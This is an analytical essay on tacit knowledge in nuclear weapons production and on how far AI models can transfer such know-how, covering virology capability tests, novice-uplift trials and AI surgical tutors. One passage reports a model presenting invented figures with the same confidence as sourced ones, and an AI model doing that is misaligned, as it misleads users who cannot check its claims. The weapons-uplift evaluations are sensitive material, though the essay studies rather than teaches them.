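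The laboratory could draw on munitions factories' generations of experience in casting explosives, but nobody had needed to treat explosives as precision parts before. Many of the laboratory's castings had flaws, and its staff rejected a large number of them. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who knew explosives well, took charge of the work in 1944. Many of his workers were young soldiers with some technical education but no experience of the trade. They learned it from the few experienced people, from each other and from failed castings.

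Just before the first test, in July 1945, there were too few good castings, and Kistiakowsky spent much of a night repairing flawed ones himself. This may mean that very few people had the skill, but he was also short of time and may not have wanted to ask anyone else to do a dangerous job.

This case probably involved more kinds of tacit knowledge than any other wartime case. The workers needed trained hands, advice from experienced colleagues that was not in the instructions, and a shared sense of which flaws mattered. But some of what they learned was new to everyone, including Kistiakowsky, because no earlier casting had had to meet such demanding requirements.

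### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government keeps its composition and manufacture secret. The Y-12 plant made it in the 1980s, then stopped, and later dismantled most of the equipment. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead the Navy carries on its submarines, and needed more Fogbank to do it.

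The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the fullest official account in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). It found that the NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank, because few records survived from the 1980s and nearly everyone who had experience making it had retired or moved on. The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in a small surviving pilot plant, and to develop a substitute in case it could not make Fogbank.

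The agency dropped the substitute almost immediately, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. It stopped the pilot work in 2003 to spend the money on other warheads. When the work resumed, staff learned that certain techniques significantly affected the product's quality, which suggests that they would have learned more if the work had continued. The new plant opened about a year late, which left half the intended time for practice. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. It made Fogbank a priority for all its laboratories and plants, in an effort called "Code Blue", but still missed its September deadline and finished the first refurbished warhead a year late.

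GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Only $22 million of this went on fixing production, though people often quote the whole figure as the cost of forgetting how to make Fogbank. Another $23 million paid for work on the substitute, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited. GAO also noted that the delay in opening the new plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the whole programme.

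The NNSA said that it "did not lose the recipe" for Fogbank, although the departure of experienced staff had made it harder to restart production from scratch (*NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009, reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). A spokesman had earlier made a similar denial in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, which reported that engineers at Oak Ridge had tried for several years to duplicate the component. The agency said it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, about a year after it found the bad batches.

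Fogbank had also become part of the argument over whether the United States should build new warheads. Supporters of new designs could say that the country was losing the ability to maintain its old ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposed that view, read the GAO's report as evidence that bad planning and management had done at least as much harm as the lack of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argued that the agency only had to give the problem some attention, and that its existing programmes could keep the warheads reliable until disarmament. Both groups had a political reason to play down the loss of skill, but the GAO's dates and figures support their point about management.

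*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, an article Los Alamos published in its own journal in 2009, reports that the quality of the original material had depended on an impurity. The people who made the material in the 1980s had not known this. The new process differed from the old one on this point, and nobody had any reason to think the difference mattered.

This makes the NNSA's denial easier to understand. The agency could have had the recipe all along and still failed, because the recipe had never been complete. It also makes Fogbank an odd example of lost tacit knowledge, because a retired expert could not have told the agency the secret. Fuller records might have helped if they had happened to include the relevant detail.

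The old staff might still have prevented the trouble. If they had stayed and kept making Fogbank as they always had, they would probably have kept getting the impurity without knowing they needed it. Similarly, the British laser builders who copied a working laser's frame got a short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered. People who keep up a practice can preserve conditions that none of them has noticed, which is a good reason to keep a production line running. When the line stops, the next team may change one of those conditions, and nobody will have known to warn them.

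### Tacit or not yet discovered

Somebody has to have tacit knowledge before a learner can pick it up from them. In 1943 nobody could make the K-25 barrier in a factory or reliably seal Hanford's fuel, so there was nobody to learn from. The months of failure on those jobs are evidence that finding things out is slow, not that one person's skill is hard to pass on to another.

In hindsight, it is easy to confuse a skill that a team lacked with a problem that nobody had yet solved. In both cases, a capable team with good documents fails repeatedly and then succeeds, often without being able to say exactly what changed. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the team needed help from someone who could already do the job. The builders of the TEA laser did, and so did Tennessee Eastman, where Lawrence's people ran each new calutron before the company's own operators took over. For the teams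 working on the barrier and the fuel cans, no such person existed.

The difference matters for anyone who learns by reading. Once people discover why their cans leak or their castings crack, they can usually write it down so the next team can avoid the mistake. Writing helps much less with an operator's touch or an inspector's eye, because a report may explain what a skilled worker is doing, but the reader still has to practise. Reports also leave out things that workers could explain but don't until somebody asks.

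The same job can require new facts at one stage and skill at another. Hanford's engineers first had to discover a way to seal the fuel. They could then put the method in a manual, and the production workers developed the skill of following it well. A later team with the manual would be spared the search but would still have to train its own workers. The years a pioneer needed are therefore a poor guide to how long a well-informed successor would take.

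Los Alamos makes plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, with the help of unusually good records from the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made thousands of pits before it closed. Jason Kritter, who runs the laboratory's data division, writes in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) that the Rocky Flats teams "documented every process in detail" and that their records lead to better decisions today. If so, Rocky Flats left its successors much fuller records than the Fogbank makers left theirs.

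The laboratory has also built a chatbot called Terrier, which runs on its classified network and lets researchers with the right clearance search more than two million documents. Terrier answers questions with results from the documents, and users can ask follow-up questions. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages the project, says a person would have needed about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of papers. Jennifer Roos, the project's technical lead, says most of the people who produced this information are no longer there.

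A tool like this could save a new pit maker from repeating an experiment that somebody did decades ago and misfiled. It can't retrieve what a machinist never wrote down or what nobody noticed was important. Kritter himself refers to lessons that "can't be found in manuals or databases", which the laboratory relies on mentors to pass on.

An AI model trained on public documents is further behind, because its training data includes neither the Rocky Flats records nor most of what the wartime teams found out, which is still secret. Governments could declassify all of it, but that would not give the model's users any practice. Someone who reads the Los Alamos article learns something about Fogbank that its original makers didn't know, but doesn't gain their ability to make it.

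## Knowledge that goes unwritten but could be told

Relational tacit knowledge should be the easiest kind to pass on in conversation, because somebody could put it into words. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, looked at why people often don't, using a physics measurement that Western laboratories failed for years to repeat. As in his laser study, scientists keep tricks to themselves, and willing experts don't realise what a newcomer lacks. Journals also give authors little room for such details. Collins did not find deliberate concealment very interesting philosophically, but it probably accounts for much of what outsiders don't know about nuclear weapons, since the law forbids the people who know from saying it.

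Experts may also do something a particular way without knowing that it matters, as some laser builders did with the short lead. Collins compares them to Stradivarius's apprentices, who learned to use his varnish long before anyone recognised its importance.

### The sapphire measurements

For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had reported that sapphire had an extraordinarily high quality factor, or Q, a measure of how slowly a material's vibrations die away. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, and the Moscow team had measured values of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured much above 50 million.

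The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times how long the vibration lasts. Energy can leak through the thread, the clamp that holds it or the remaining air, and any leak makes the crystal look worse than it is. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian results, while others wondered whether the Russians simply had better crystals, perhaps grown for military use.

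In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Chekhov then worked for a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried twenty ways of hanging it over three weeks but never got a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him about it, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and after a week of very long days they measured a Q of more than 100 million. By September a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

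Groups usually learned the measurement by working with the Russians, but in July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had replicated the result independently.

Much of what Chekhov taught the Glasgow group could have been written in a letter. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. He took half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurement, so he could make more attempts. He used a much shorter thread than they did, and fine silk instead of their steel piano wire. The Russians' book, available in English since 1985, showed the short thread in a diagram, but a reader could easily have taken the diagram for a rough sketch. The book also said that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important, and gave pork fat as an example. The Glasgow group had been using a laboratory grease, and switched to lard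 after watching Chekhov. He sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and the group found by trial and error that this worked only for people with the right skin.

Other lessons were harder to put into words. One of the Glasgow physicists judged the amount of grease by the band it left on the crystal, and could say only that he had a feel for it. The group's leader thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a reading after getting the same one all morning, whereas Chekhov would go on making tiny changes for days. Collins suggests that authors could write some of this down by reporting how many months and attempts a measurement took, both the first time and once they were used to it.

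A few days in Moscow also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian results were right. They had not yet seen a high reading, but they trusted the results because the Russians worked so carefully. They stayed confident through months of failure, and even after Chekhov admitted his mistake about the crystal. A learner who doubts that a method works will give up sooner, so trust in the teacher can decide whether the learner succeeds.

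### How a conversation finds the missing detail

Three weeks of careful work in Glasgow had not revealed that the crystal was a poor one, but an exchange of emails did. Conversations of this kind tend to follow the same steps:

1. The learner reports what they did and what went wrong.
2. The teacher compares this with how the work normally goes and asks about things the learner didn't mention.
3. The teacher uses the answers to work out which causes are likely.
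4. The teacher supplies the missing detail, or suggests a trial that would help to choose between two causes.
5. The learner tries it and reports back.

The teacher's questions help most when teacher and learner have been paying attention to different things, because the learner no longer has to know what to ask. They help less with habits the teacher has never noticed, although repeated failures may lead the teacher to examine those too. The conversation also depends on what the learner reports. The laser builder who stood his capacitor on the bench would have said, truthfully, that he had followed the circuit diagram. Only somebody who thought to ask how he had laid out the parts could have helped him.

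The teacher must also have the missing detail or be able to infer it. Chekhov could look up the crystal in a notebook. A stranger might have suggested trying a different crystal, but could not have known that this one was poor. The laser lead was a more promising case, because an electrical engineer who had never built a laser might have guessed the problem after hearing where the capacitor was. No teacher had the missing detail about Fogbank's impurity.

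### What a model could supply

A conversational model can take part in all five steps, and it has usually been trained on far more text than any one teacher has read. If its training data included the Russians' book, it might have connected Glasgow's low readings with the remark about pork fat. This is an advantage over a library, where readers have to recognise an important sentence themselves. Much relational knowledge may already be published, but not where the person who needs it would look, or not with enough emphasis.

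Some trades in weapons work closely resemble civilian ones. Machinists, chemists and vacuum engineers have written a great deal about what goes wrong in their work and how they fixed it. A model can use this material to answer questions about common faults, and can prompt the learner for the details an experienced colleague would want. The more a job resembles ordinary industrial work, the more of its relational knowledge a model is likely to have.

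A conversational AI is much less likely to have knowledge that a government classified, that nobody recorded, or that belonged to one workshop. It can't identify a slightly misaligned machine or a bad batch of material unless the learner reports something that reveals the problem. It may still offer an answer from a related trade, but that can be inadequate, as ordinary munitions experience was for the castings at Los Alamos.

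A learner would have trouble telling the good answers from the bad ones. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had chemists test whether it could help with chemical weapons. They found the model useful in several ways, including correcting known points of failure in written procedures. But it gave figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them from other figures or made them up, and the chemists could tell which only by recalculating them. The Glasgow physicists came to trust Chekhov partly because when he predicted that a change would make a reading worse, it did. A user could check a model the same way, though each check would take time and materials.

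### Tests of expert troubleshooting

The best-known test of whether models have this sort of practical knowledge comes from virology. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, many with images, about problems in laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that runs it, says it covers basic, tacit and visual knowledge and leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model gets credit only for picking out every correct one and no others. Someone guessing blindly would get a four-statement question right about once in sixteen tries and a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand.

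Expert virologists scored about 22% on the test, answering questions in their own specialties with internet access. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models used in research. By April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 52.0%, and SecureBio found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done so.

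Newer scores come from a revised version of the test, so they are not directly comparable with the older ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the 107 questions that need no images. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions.

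Models also do well on similar tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that a model built for programming did about as well as human experts on questions about molecular biology troubleshooting. According to the same report, the model did no better than other models on questions Meta commissioned specifically to test tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work.

These results are strong evidence that models have a lot of relational knowledge, at least in biology. Every VCT question had to have an answer that an expert could write down, so the test measures knowledge that people can tell, even if they seldom do. The comparison with experts is less fair than it looks, because they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, which is how a scientist would normally find out something that isn't in print. The questions also describe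 the problem clearly and list the possible answers. At the bench, a learner has to notice and describe what is wrong, and a teacher has to think of the possible causes.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a conversation in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave the VCT and other written tests to ten people with no scientific background, who could use several AI models for some questions and only the internet for others. On the VCT, these novices scored 27.7% with the models, slightly ahead of the experts, and 5.1% without them.

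The participants thought the models helped most by explaining concepts and finding information. Only 12% rated spotting errors as the most useful help. But an automated analysis of their written answers suggested that error correction may have contributed more to their scores than explanation did. This roughly fits the idea that the back-and-forth of a conversation matters, although the estimate was very imprecise. Zhang and colleagues also found that models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help, so some of the models' knowledge was not reaching the novices. When participants with access to models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

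Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be making expertise and tacit knowledge less of a barrier to making biological weapons. Their results support this for expertise that people can state, but provide little evidence about expertise that people can't, because all the work took place on a computer.

Novices did far worse when they had to write a whole plan. Reflection AI gave twenty people without scientific training five hours to plan a difficult laboratory project involving a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Both models had answered about half of the written VCT questions correctly, but seventeen of the twenty participants scored zero. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure uplift, and Beam refuses many dangerous requests, which may explain some of the zeros. Still, a model that could answer experts' questions was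 not enough for most participants, who also had to know which questions the project raised and fit the answers together.

People with more training may benefit more from a model. In another exercise, Anthropic asked six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams led by general biologists produced better plans than any of the three led by specialists in plant disease. With only six teams, the result could be partly luck, and the graders judged only the written plans. But the result suggests that a model can give a trained scientist much of what specialists in a neighbouring field know.

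Virology is also unusually easy for a model to learn, because thousands of laboratories do similar work and publish openly. Some nuclear weapons work is done in very few places, and much of it is secret. The VCT scores are therefore better evidence of what a model could tell a weapons programme's chemists and machinists about ordinary parts of their trades than of what it could tell them about the weapon.

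### Published assessments of AI and nuclear expertise

There seems to be no public equivalent of the VCT for nuclear weapons work. Allison and Herzog (2025) nevertheless warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that in the worst case AI systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years, "especially in compressing tacit knowledge". In their conclusion, however, they write that general-purpose models "diffuse tacit knowledge at consumer electronics prices", as if this were already happening.

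They build a mathematical model of a race between technologies that help a country make weapons secretly and technologies that help others detect it. Each side has a score, and the difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P(t) is the would-be weapon maker's capability in year t, and D(t) is the detectors' capability. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the detectors begin well ahead. Detection improves in occasional jumps, while P follows an S-shaped curve:

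P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The ceiling of 120 represents physical limits, such as how much material a plant can produce. The growth rate g depends on how quickly the weapon maker's capability initially doubles, and Allison and Herzog try three values. They calculate the chance that at least one secret weapons programme goes undetected over ten years. In one version countries attempt secret programmes at a constant rate, and in the other more countries try once they see that detection has fallen behind.

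| Scenario | Doubling time | Where the doubling time comes from | Chance at a constant rate | Chance if more countries try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | Spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images | 16% | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | Moore's law, and the time between GPT-4 and o3 | 23% | 30% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | Recent growth in some AI capabilities | 33% | 76% |

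None of the three doubling times measures how much skill a person gains from an AI model. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, and the seven-month figure describes what AI systems can do by themselves. The equations also have no separate term for tacit knowledge, so if AI passed on none of it, the results would stay the same unless somebody chose a lower growth rate. Allison and Herzog therefore assume the compression of tacit knowledge, and the high percentages in the last row aren't evidence for it. They call the index a way to organise thinking rather than a prediction, and say that they chose some of the numbers because they were plausible.

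Allison and Herzog's supporting argument is also thin on this point. One of the two works they cite for the compression of tacit knowledge is a philosophy article about what language models themselves know, not what their users can learn. They also respond to a sceptic who thinks states will struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they have in the past. They reply that AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. But the racers already knew how to fly drones, whereas being good at using a chatbot doesn't mean someone has learned to make anything.

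In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, held a series of workshops on nuclear risks with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that experts said at the outset that progress would be hard without deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. To avoid this problem, the workshops covered the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities instead of weapons development.

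The experts thought the main obstacle for a malicious actor was getting suitable material, not "hazardous nuclear knowledge". That view is sensible for a terrorist group, which could hardly make its own material, but it applies less well to a state that can produce uranium or plutonium and then has to turn it into a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum also calls its findings preliminary, and the workshops did not test any models.

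In its May 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had assessed its models for nuclear and radiological risks, but the results were not published. The agency gave Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance because the details were sensitive. That August, the company announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in early tests. This figure doesn't measure how much anyone could learn from a worrying conversation.

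OpenAI published scores in 2025 on multiple-choice questions about nuclear and radiological subjects, but said that using no classified information limited what it could assess. Other developers don't treat nuclear weapons as a separate risk. Reflection AI, for example, assessed Beam for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Public sources can't show whether current models can supply the unwritten details of weapons work, or could infer them from neighbouring trades. The nuclear security agency is much better placed to find out, because its laboratories employ people who do the work and can compare a model's answers with classified records. It also has good reason to keep the results secret, since publishing which answers were right would reveal some of the laboratories' knowledge.

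## How far words can teach a manual skill

A virologist can write down why a culture failed, but a welder can't write down the steadiness of hand that keeps her seams even. Harry Collins calls this kind of skill somatic tacit knowledge, and people acquire it by practising, as children do when they learn to ride a bicycle. Yet instructors talk constantly while they teach manual skills, and psychologists and surgeons have measured how much the talk helps in sport, laboratory tasks and simulated operations. None of their experiments involved weapons work, but a machinist in a weapons plant presumably learns to control a tool in much the same way as any other machinist.

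### From thinking to habit

In their 1967 textbook *Human Performance*, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner described three stages of learning a skill. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do. They have to think about the order of the steps and where to look, and they make large mistakes. In the associative stage, they know the steps, perform them more smoothly and start to notice their own errors. In the autonomous stage, they can do the job with little attention and may be able to talk while doing it. People move between the stages gradually, and some never reach the last one.

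Instruction helps most in the cognitive stage because much of what a beginner lacks is information. A new welder needs to know which part of the joint to watch and what a bad seam looks like, and an instructor can tell her both in a minute. After six months she knows this, and she differs from an expert mainly in small details of speed, angle and pressure. Even if somebody could describe those details, she would struggle to turn the description into movement.

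Explanation can still be useful to people whose work has become automatic. *The Virtual Operative Assistant* (Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2020) argues that surgical apprentices often learn a task through repetition without understanding its components. When there are complications, they may be unable to slow down and think, as a driver has to when the car slides on ice.

Skilled people also give unreliable accounts of what they do. Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, describes Doyle's study of cyclists. Wet tyre tracks on dry ground show that riders start a turn by briefly turning the front wheel the other way, though most believe they start by pointing the handlebars where they want to go. A coach could therefore sincerely describe something he doesn't do, and a language model trained on many such explanations could easily repeat the mistake.

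Speed is another difficulty. Gourlay notes that many movements, especially in sport, end before the nervous system can use feedback about them. A coach's words can change the next attempt at such a movement, but not the current one.

### The power law of practice

People get faster at most tasks as they repeat them, but each further improvement takes more repetitions than the last. Psychologists often describe this with a power law:

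T = aN^(−b)

T is the time taken by attempt N, a is the time taken by the first attempt, and b is the rate of learning. A larger b means the time falls more steeply. If b is 0.3, the learner's time drops by about 19% each time the number of attempts doubles.

Suppose a trainee welder takes 60 minutes over her first joint (a) and has a learning rate (b) of 0.3. A coach might lower a by giving her a better start, or raise b by helping her learn more from each attempt. A coach might also merely spare her the first three attempts, so that she begins at the level she would otherwise have reached on her fourth.

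| Trainee | Attempt 1 (minutes) | Attempt 10 (minutes) | Attempt 100 (minutes) | First attempt in 15 minutes or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching (a = 60, b = 0.3) | 60.0 | 30.1 | 15.1 | 102nd |
| Better start (a = 40, b = 0.3) | 40.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 27th |
| Faster learning (a = 60, b = 0.4) | 60.0 | 23.9 | 9.5 | 32nd |
| Spared three attempts | 39.6 | 27.8 | 14.9 | 99th |

The trainee with the better start stays ahead of the faster learner until the 57th attempt, then stays behind. The trainee who was spared three attempts does as well as the better starter on the first day, but by the hundredth attempt she has almost no advantage over someone without a coach.

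Good advice could give her a better method, in which case she may keep a proportional advantage for as long as she does the work. Or she might have learned the same thing by her fourth joint anyway, in which case the advice saves her only three joints. An experiment that tests people once, soon after they start, can't distinguish these cases.

The law is only a rough guide. It usually describes averages over many people, and later researchers found that an exponential curve often fits individual learners better. It also describes speed, not quality. But improvement can continue for a long time. In 1959 the psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman reported that operators of cigar-making machines were still getting faster after about two years, by which time they had made millions of cigars.

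### What coaches can usefully say

Learners can get feedback on the result, meaning how far they missed by, or on the movement that caused the miss. For simple actions, feedback on the result may be enough. In a 1932 experiment by Trowbridge and Cason, blindfolded people practised drawing lines of a set length. Those who heard the exact size of each error improved more than those who heard only "right" or "wrong", and people who heard nothing useful didn't improve.

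More complicated movements need more explanation. Kernodle and Carlton (1992) had people practise throwing with their weaker arm over several weeks. Some heard only how far the ball went, and others also watched a video of their throw. The video alone helped little. The people who improved most were also told what to look for in it or what to change on the next throw. Since everyone practised the same amount, this is good evidence that spoken instruction can help teach a manual skill.

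According to the guidance hypothesis, which Richard Schmidt and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, frequent feedback improves performance during practice but can lead learners to depend on it, so they do worse when it stops. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) taught people to move a lever in a set pattern, giving some feedback after every attempt and others after about half of them, with less towards the end. The two groups did about equally well in practice, but the group with less feedback did better in a later test without feedback. Wulf and Shea (2002) caution that results from such simple tasks may not apply to complicated skills, where beginners may need more feedback for longer.

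Researchers have argued more about where learners should direct their attention. A golf coach can tell a beginner to think about the club (an external focus) or her arms (an internal focus). In 2021 Chua and colleagues pooled the experiments and found that an external focus was better. *Beyond the pooled mean* (2026) quotes the average advantage they found as 0.264 standard deviations for immediate performance (73 results) and 0.583 for retention (40 results). Coaches and physiotherapists have built guidelines on these figures.

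McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, reanalysed the data on the assumption that researchers had been more likely to publish positive results. The estimated benefit shrank to 0.01 for performance and 0.15 for retention, and the evidence slightly favoured no effect. However, *The farther, the better* (2025) pooled eleven studies and found an advantage of 0.59 for thinking about something distant, such as a target, over thinking about the body. The results varied so widely between studies that the true benefit could be anywhere from small to very large. McKay's group seems to have the better case, because a method that appears to work well only when unpublished experiments are left out probably doesn't work very well.

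The evidence for other popular advice has weakened in the same way. Published experiments suggested that letting learners control parts of their own practice improved learning by 0.54 standard deviations. *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs* (2023) used models that allow for selective reporting and estimated that the true effect is between small and zero. A conversational AI that had read all of sports psychology would therefore know many ways to phrase an instruction, but most of them might make little difference.

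Some researchers have asked whether learners do better with fewer words. Richard Masters (1992) gave one group of novice golfers detailed written instructions on putting. Another group had no instructions and had to call out random letters while they practised, to keep them from working out their own rules. When he then put everyone under pressure, the uninstructed golfers kept improving and the instructed ones did not. But the uninstructed golfers no longer had to call out letters by then, which may explain some of their improvement. Researchers at McMaster University have published a critical reanalysis of six later papers on this kind of learning.

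An analogy can replace a list of rules. Liao and Masters (2001) told beginners at table tennis to move the bat as if up the longest side of a right-angled triangle. They learned a topspin shot about as well as beginners given a dozen separate instructions, and kept it up better while counting backwards. Such analogies are easy to pass on in words, but someone has to find one that works.

Demonstration conveys some things that description can't. Ashford, Bennett and Davids (2006) pooled studies comparing people who watched a demonstration with people who only practised. Watching improved the form of people's movements by 0.77 standard deviations, but improved their results, such as how often they hit a target, by only 0.17.

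### AI tutors for simulated brain surgery

The most thorough trials of AI coaching in a manual skill come from a laboratory at McGill University in Montreal. Medical students there practise removing a simulated brain tumour. One handle controls a suction tool and the other controls forceps, and both resist the student's hands as real tissue would. The simulator records how hard the students press, how far apart they hold the tools and how much bleeding they cause. A program trained on the movements of neurosurgeons and students scores each performance from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

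Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, divided 70 students with no surgical experience into three groups. After each practice operation, the first group received feedback from an AI tutor that compared four of their measurements with those of experts. The second received feedback from senior trainee neurosurgeons who had watched remotely on a screen, and the third received none. By the fifth operation, the AI group scored 0.14 on average, compared with −0.62 for the group with human instructors and −0.56 for the group with no feedback.

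That difference is large, but the AI tutor had an unfair advantage because it taught students to improve measurements closely related to their score, while the human instructors didn't know what the program measured. Fazlollahi and colleagues also had experts rate videos of a longer, more realistic operation without knowing who had taught whom. On a seven-point scale, the AI group averaged 4.63, the group with human instructors 4.40 and the group with no feedback 3.86, but none of these overall differences was statistically significant. The AI group did improve on several measurements that the tutor never mentioned, so they had learned more than how to meet the tutor's targets.

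But *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (2023) compared 46 of the students with 14 experts and found that the AI-taught students had become less efficient by some measures. A human teacher might have noticed that students were becoming too cautious, but the AI tutor could give feedback only on what its designers had chosen to measure.

In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (2024), Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues gave the human instructors a fairer chance by letting them stand beside the students, talk to them during the operation and demonstrate the technique afterwards. A newer AI tutor also gave spoken advice during the operation, then showed students clips of their mistakes. Among the 97 students, the AI group scored 0.33 higher than the instructors' group by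 the fifth practice. But there was no real difference on the realistic operation, done without feedback, where the AI group averaged −0.23 and the instructors' group −0.26.

The guidance hypothesis would predict this, because students who had relied on the AI tutor's prompts had to do without them. But the realistic operation was also harder, so the students may have found it difficult to apply what they had learned. The expert ratings were similar for the two groups, at 4.30 and 4.11, but they don't settle the question because the two raters agreed on exact scores about as often as they would by chance.

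The newer tutor's advice was simple enough to print on a card. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) lists all six instructions, including "Try to decrease the amount of force you are applying with your aspirator" and "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance." The advice helped because of its timing. The program checked the student's movements five times a second and played an instruction when a measurement had been well outside the expert range for more than a second.

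Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, tested whether better-worded instruction would improve students' performance in simulated surgery. An AI program detected the errors for all 87 students. One group heard the AI tutor's standard instructions, another heard a trainee neurosurgeon read out the same words, and a third heard a different trainee explain each error in his own words. On the realistic operation, the third group scored 0.20 higher than the group that heard the AI tutor and 0.18 higher than the group that heard a trainee read the standard instructions.

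So words matter once somebody knows what has gone wrong. Davidovic and colleagues found that the students given personal explanations also pressed much less hard with the suction tool than the AI group. But one person gave all the personal explanations, and he may just have been a good teacher. The groups also scored about the same overall on a last practice operation without feedback. Giglio and colleagues suggest the students were tired, though the group given personal explanations did better again on the next, longer operation.

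A language model could take over this part of the job, using the measurements to explain each error in a way that suited the student, as the trainee neurosurgeon did. The McGill trials did not test this, but they suggest that such a tutor would need the simulator's measurements as much as the conversation.

Other studies have found less striking results. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Sun and Liu with 124 students, in which experts rated the AI-taught group at 3.90 and the human-taught group at 4.20, not a significant difference. When Shah and colleagues pooled that trial with two of McGill's, neither method was clearly better. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) found that expert ratings were 0.20 points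 higher with AI tutoring, but Hanna and colleagues thought the difference too small and uncertain to mean much. The two reviews share some trials, so they don't independently confirm each other.

An AI tutor that roughly matches a human instructor is still valuable where instructors are scarce. But McGill's tutors taught beginners in short sessions on a simulator that measured everything. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet know whether students keep the skill or can use it on a patient.

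### A chatbot and a set of videos

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (2025) describes a trial in which sensors measured the force and tension that students used when stitching. Students who received feedback on these measurements improved more than students with expert teachers, who can't see force and have to judge mainly by the finished stitch. A conversational AI that receives only text has no such measurements and can't see the stitch either. It depends on what learners report, and beginners are bad at noticing what their hands are doing.

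Still, talk alone may help someone learn a manual skill. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Application Capability of ChatGPT as an Instructor in Skills Education*, gave 187 dental students in Wuhan a week to learn a procedure from videos. About half could also use the free version of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, to ask questions and check the steps. The students then performed the procedure in desktop virtual reality software, which marked them. Those with ChatGPT averaged 73.1 out of 100 and the others 65.5, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

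Almost all of the benefit went to students who had done poorly on a test of mentally rotating objects. In that half, the average was 70.2 with ChatGPT and 55.4 without. Among students with good spatial ability, the averages were 76.6 and 73.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot more likely helped students understand the videos, which is part of the cognitive stage, than trained their fingers, since there is no obvious reason why finger training would mainly help those who struggled to picture the procedure. All the students were in their fourth or fifth year and already knew the theory, so a complete novice might have had more trouble asking useful questions.

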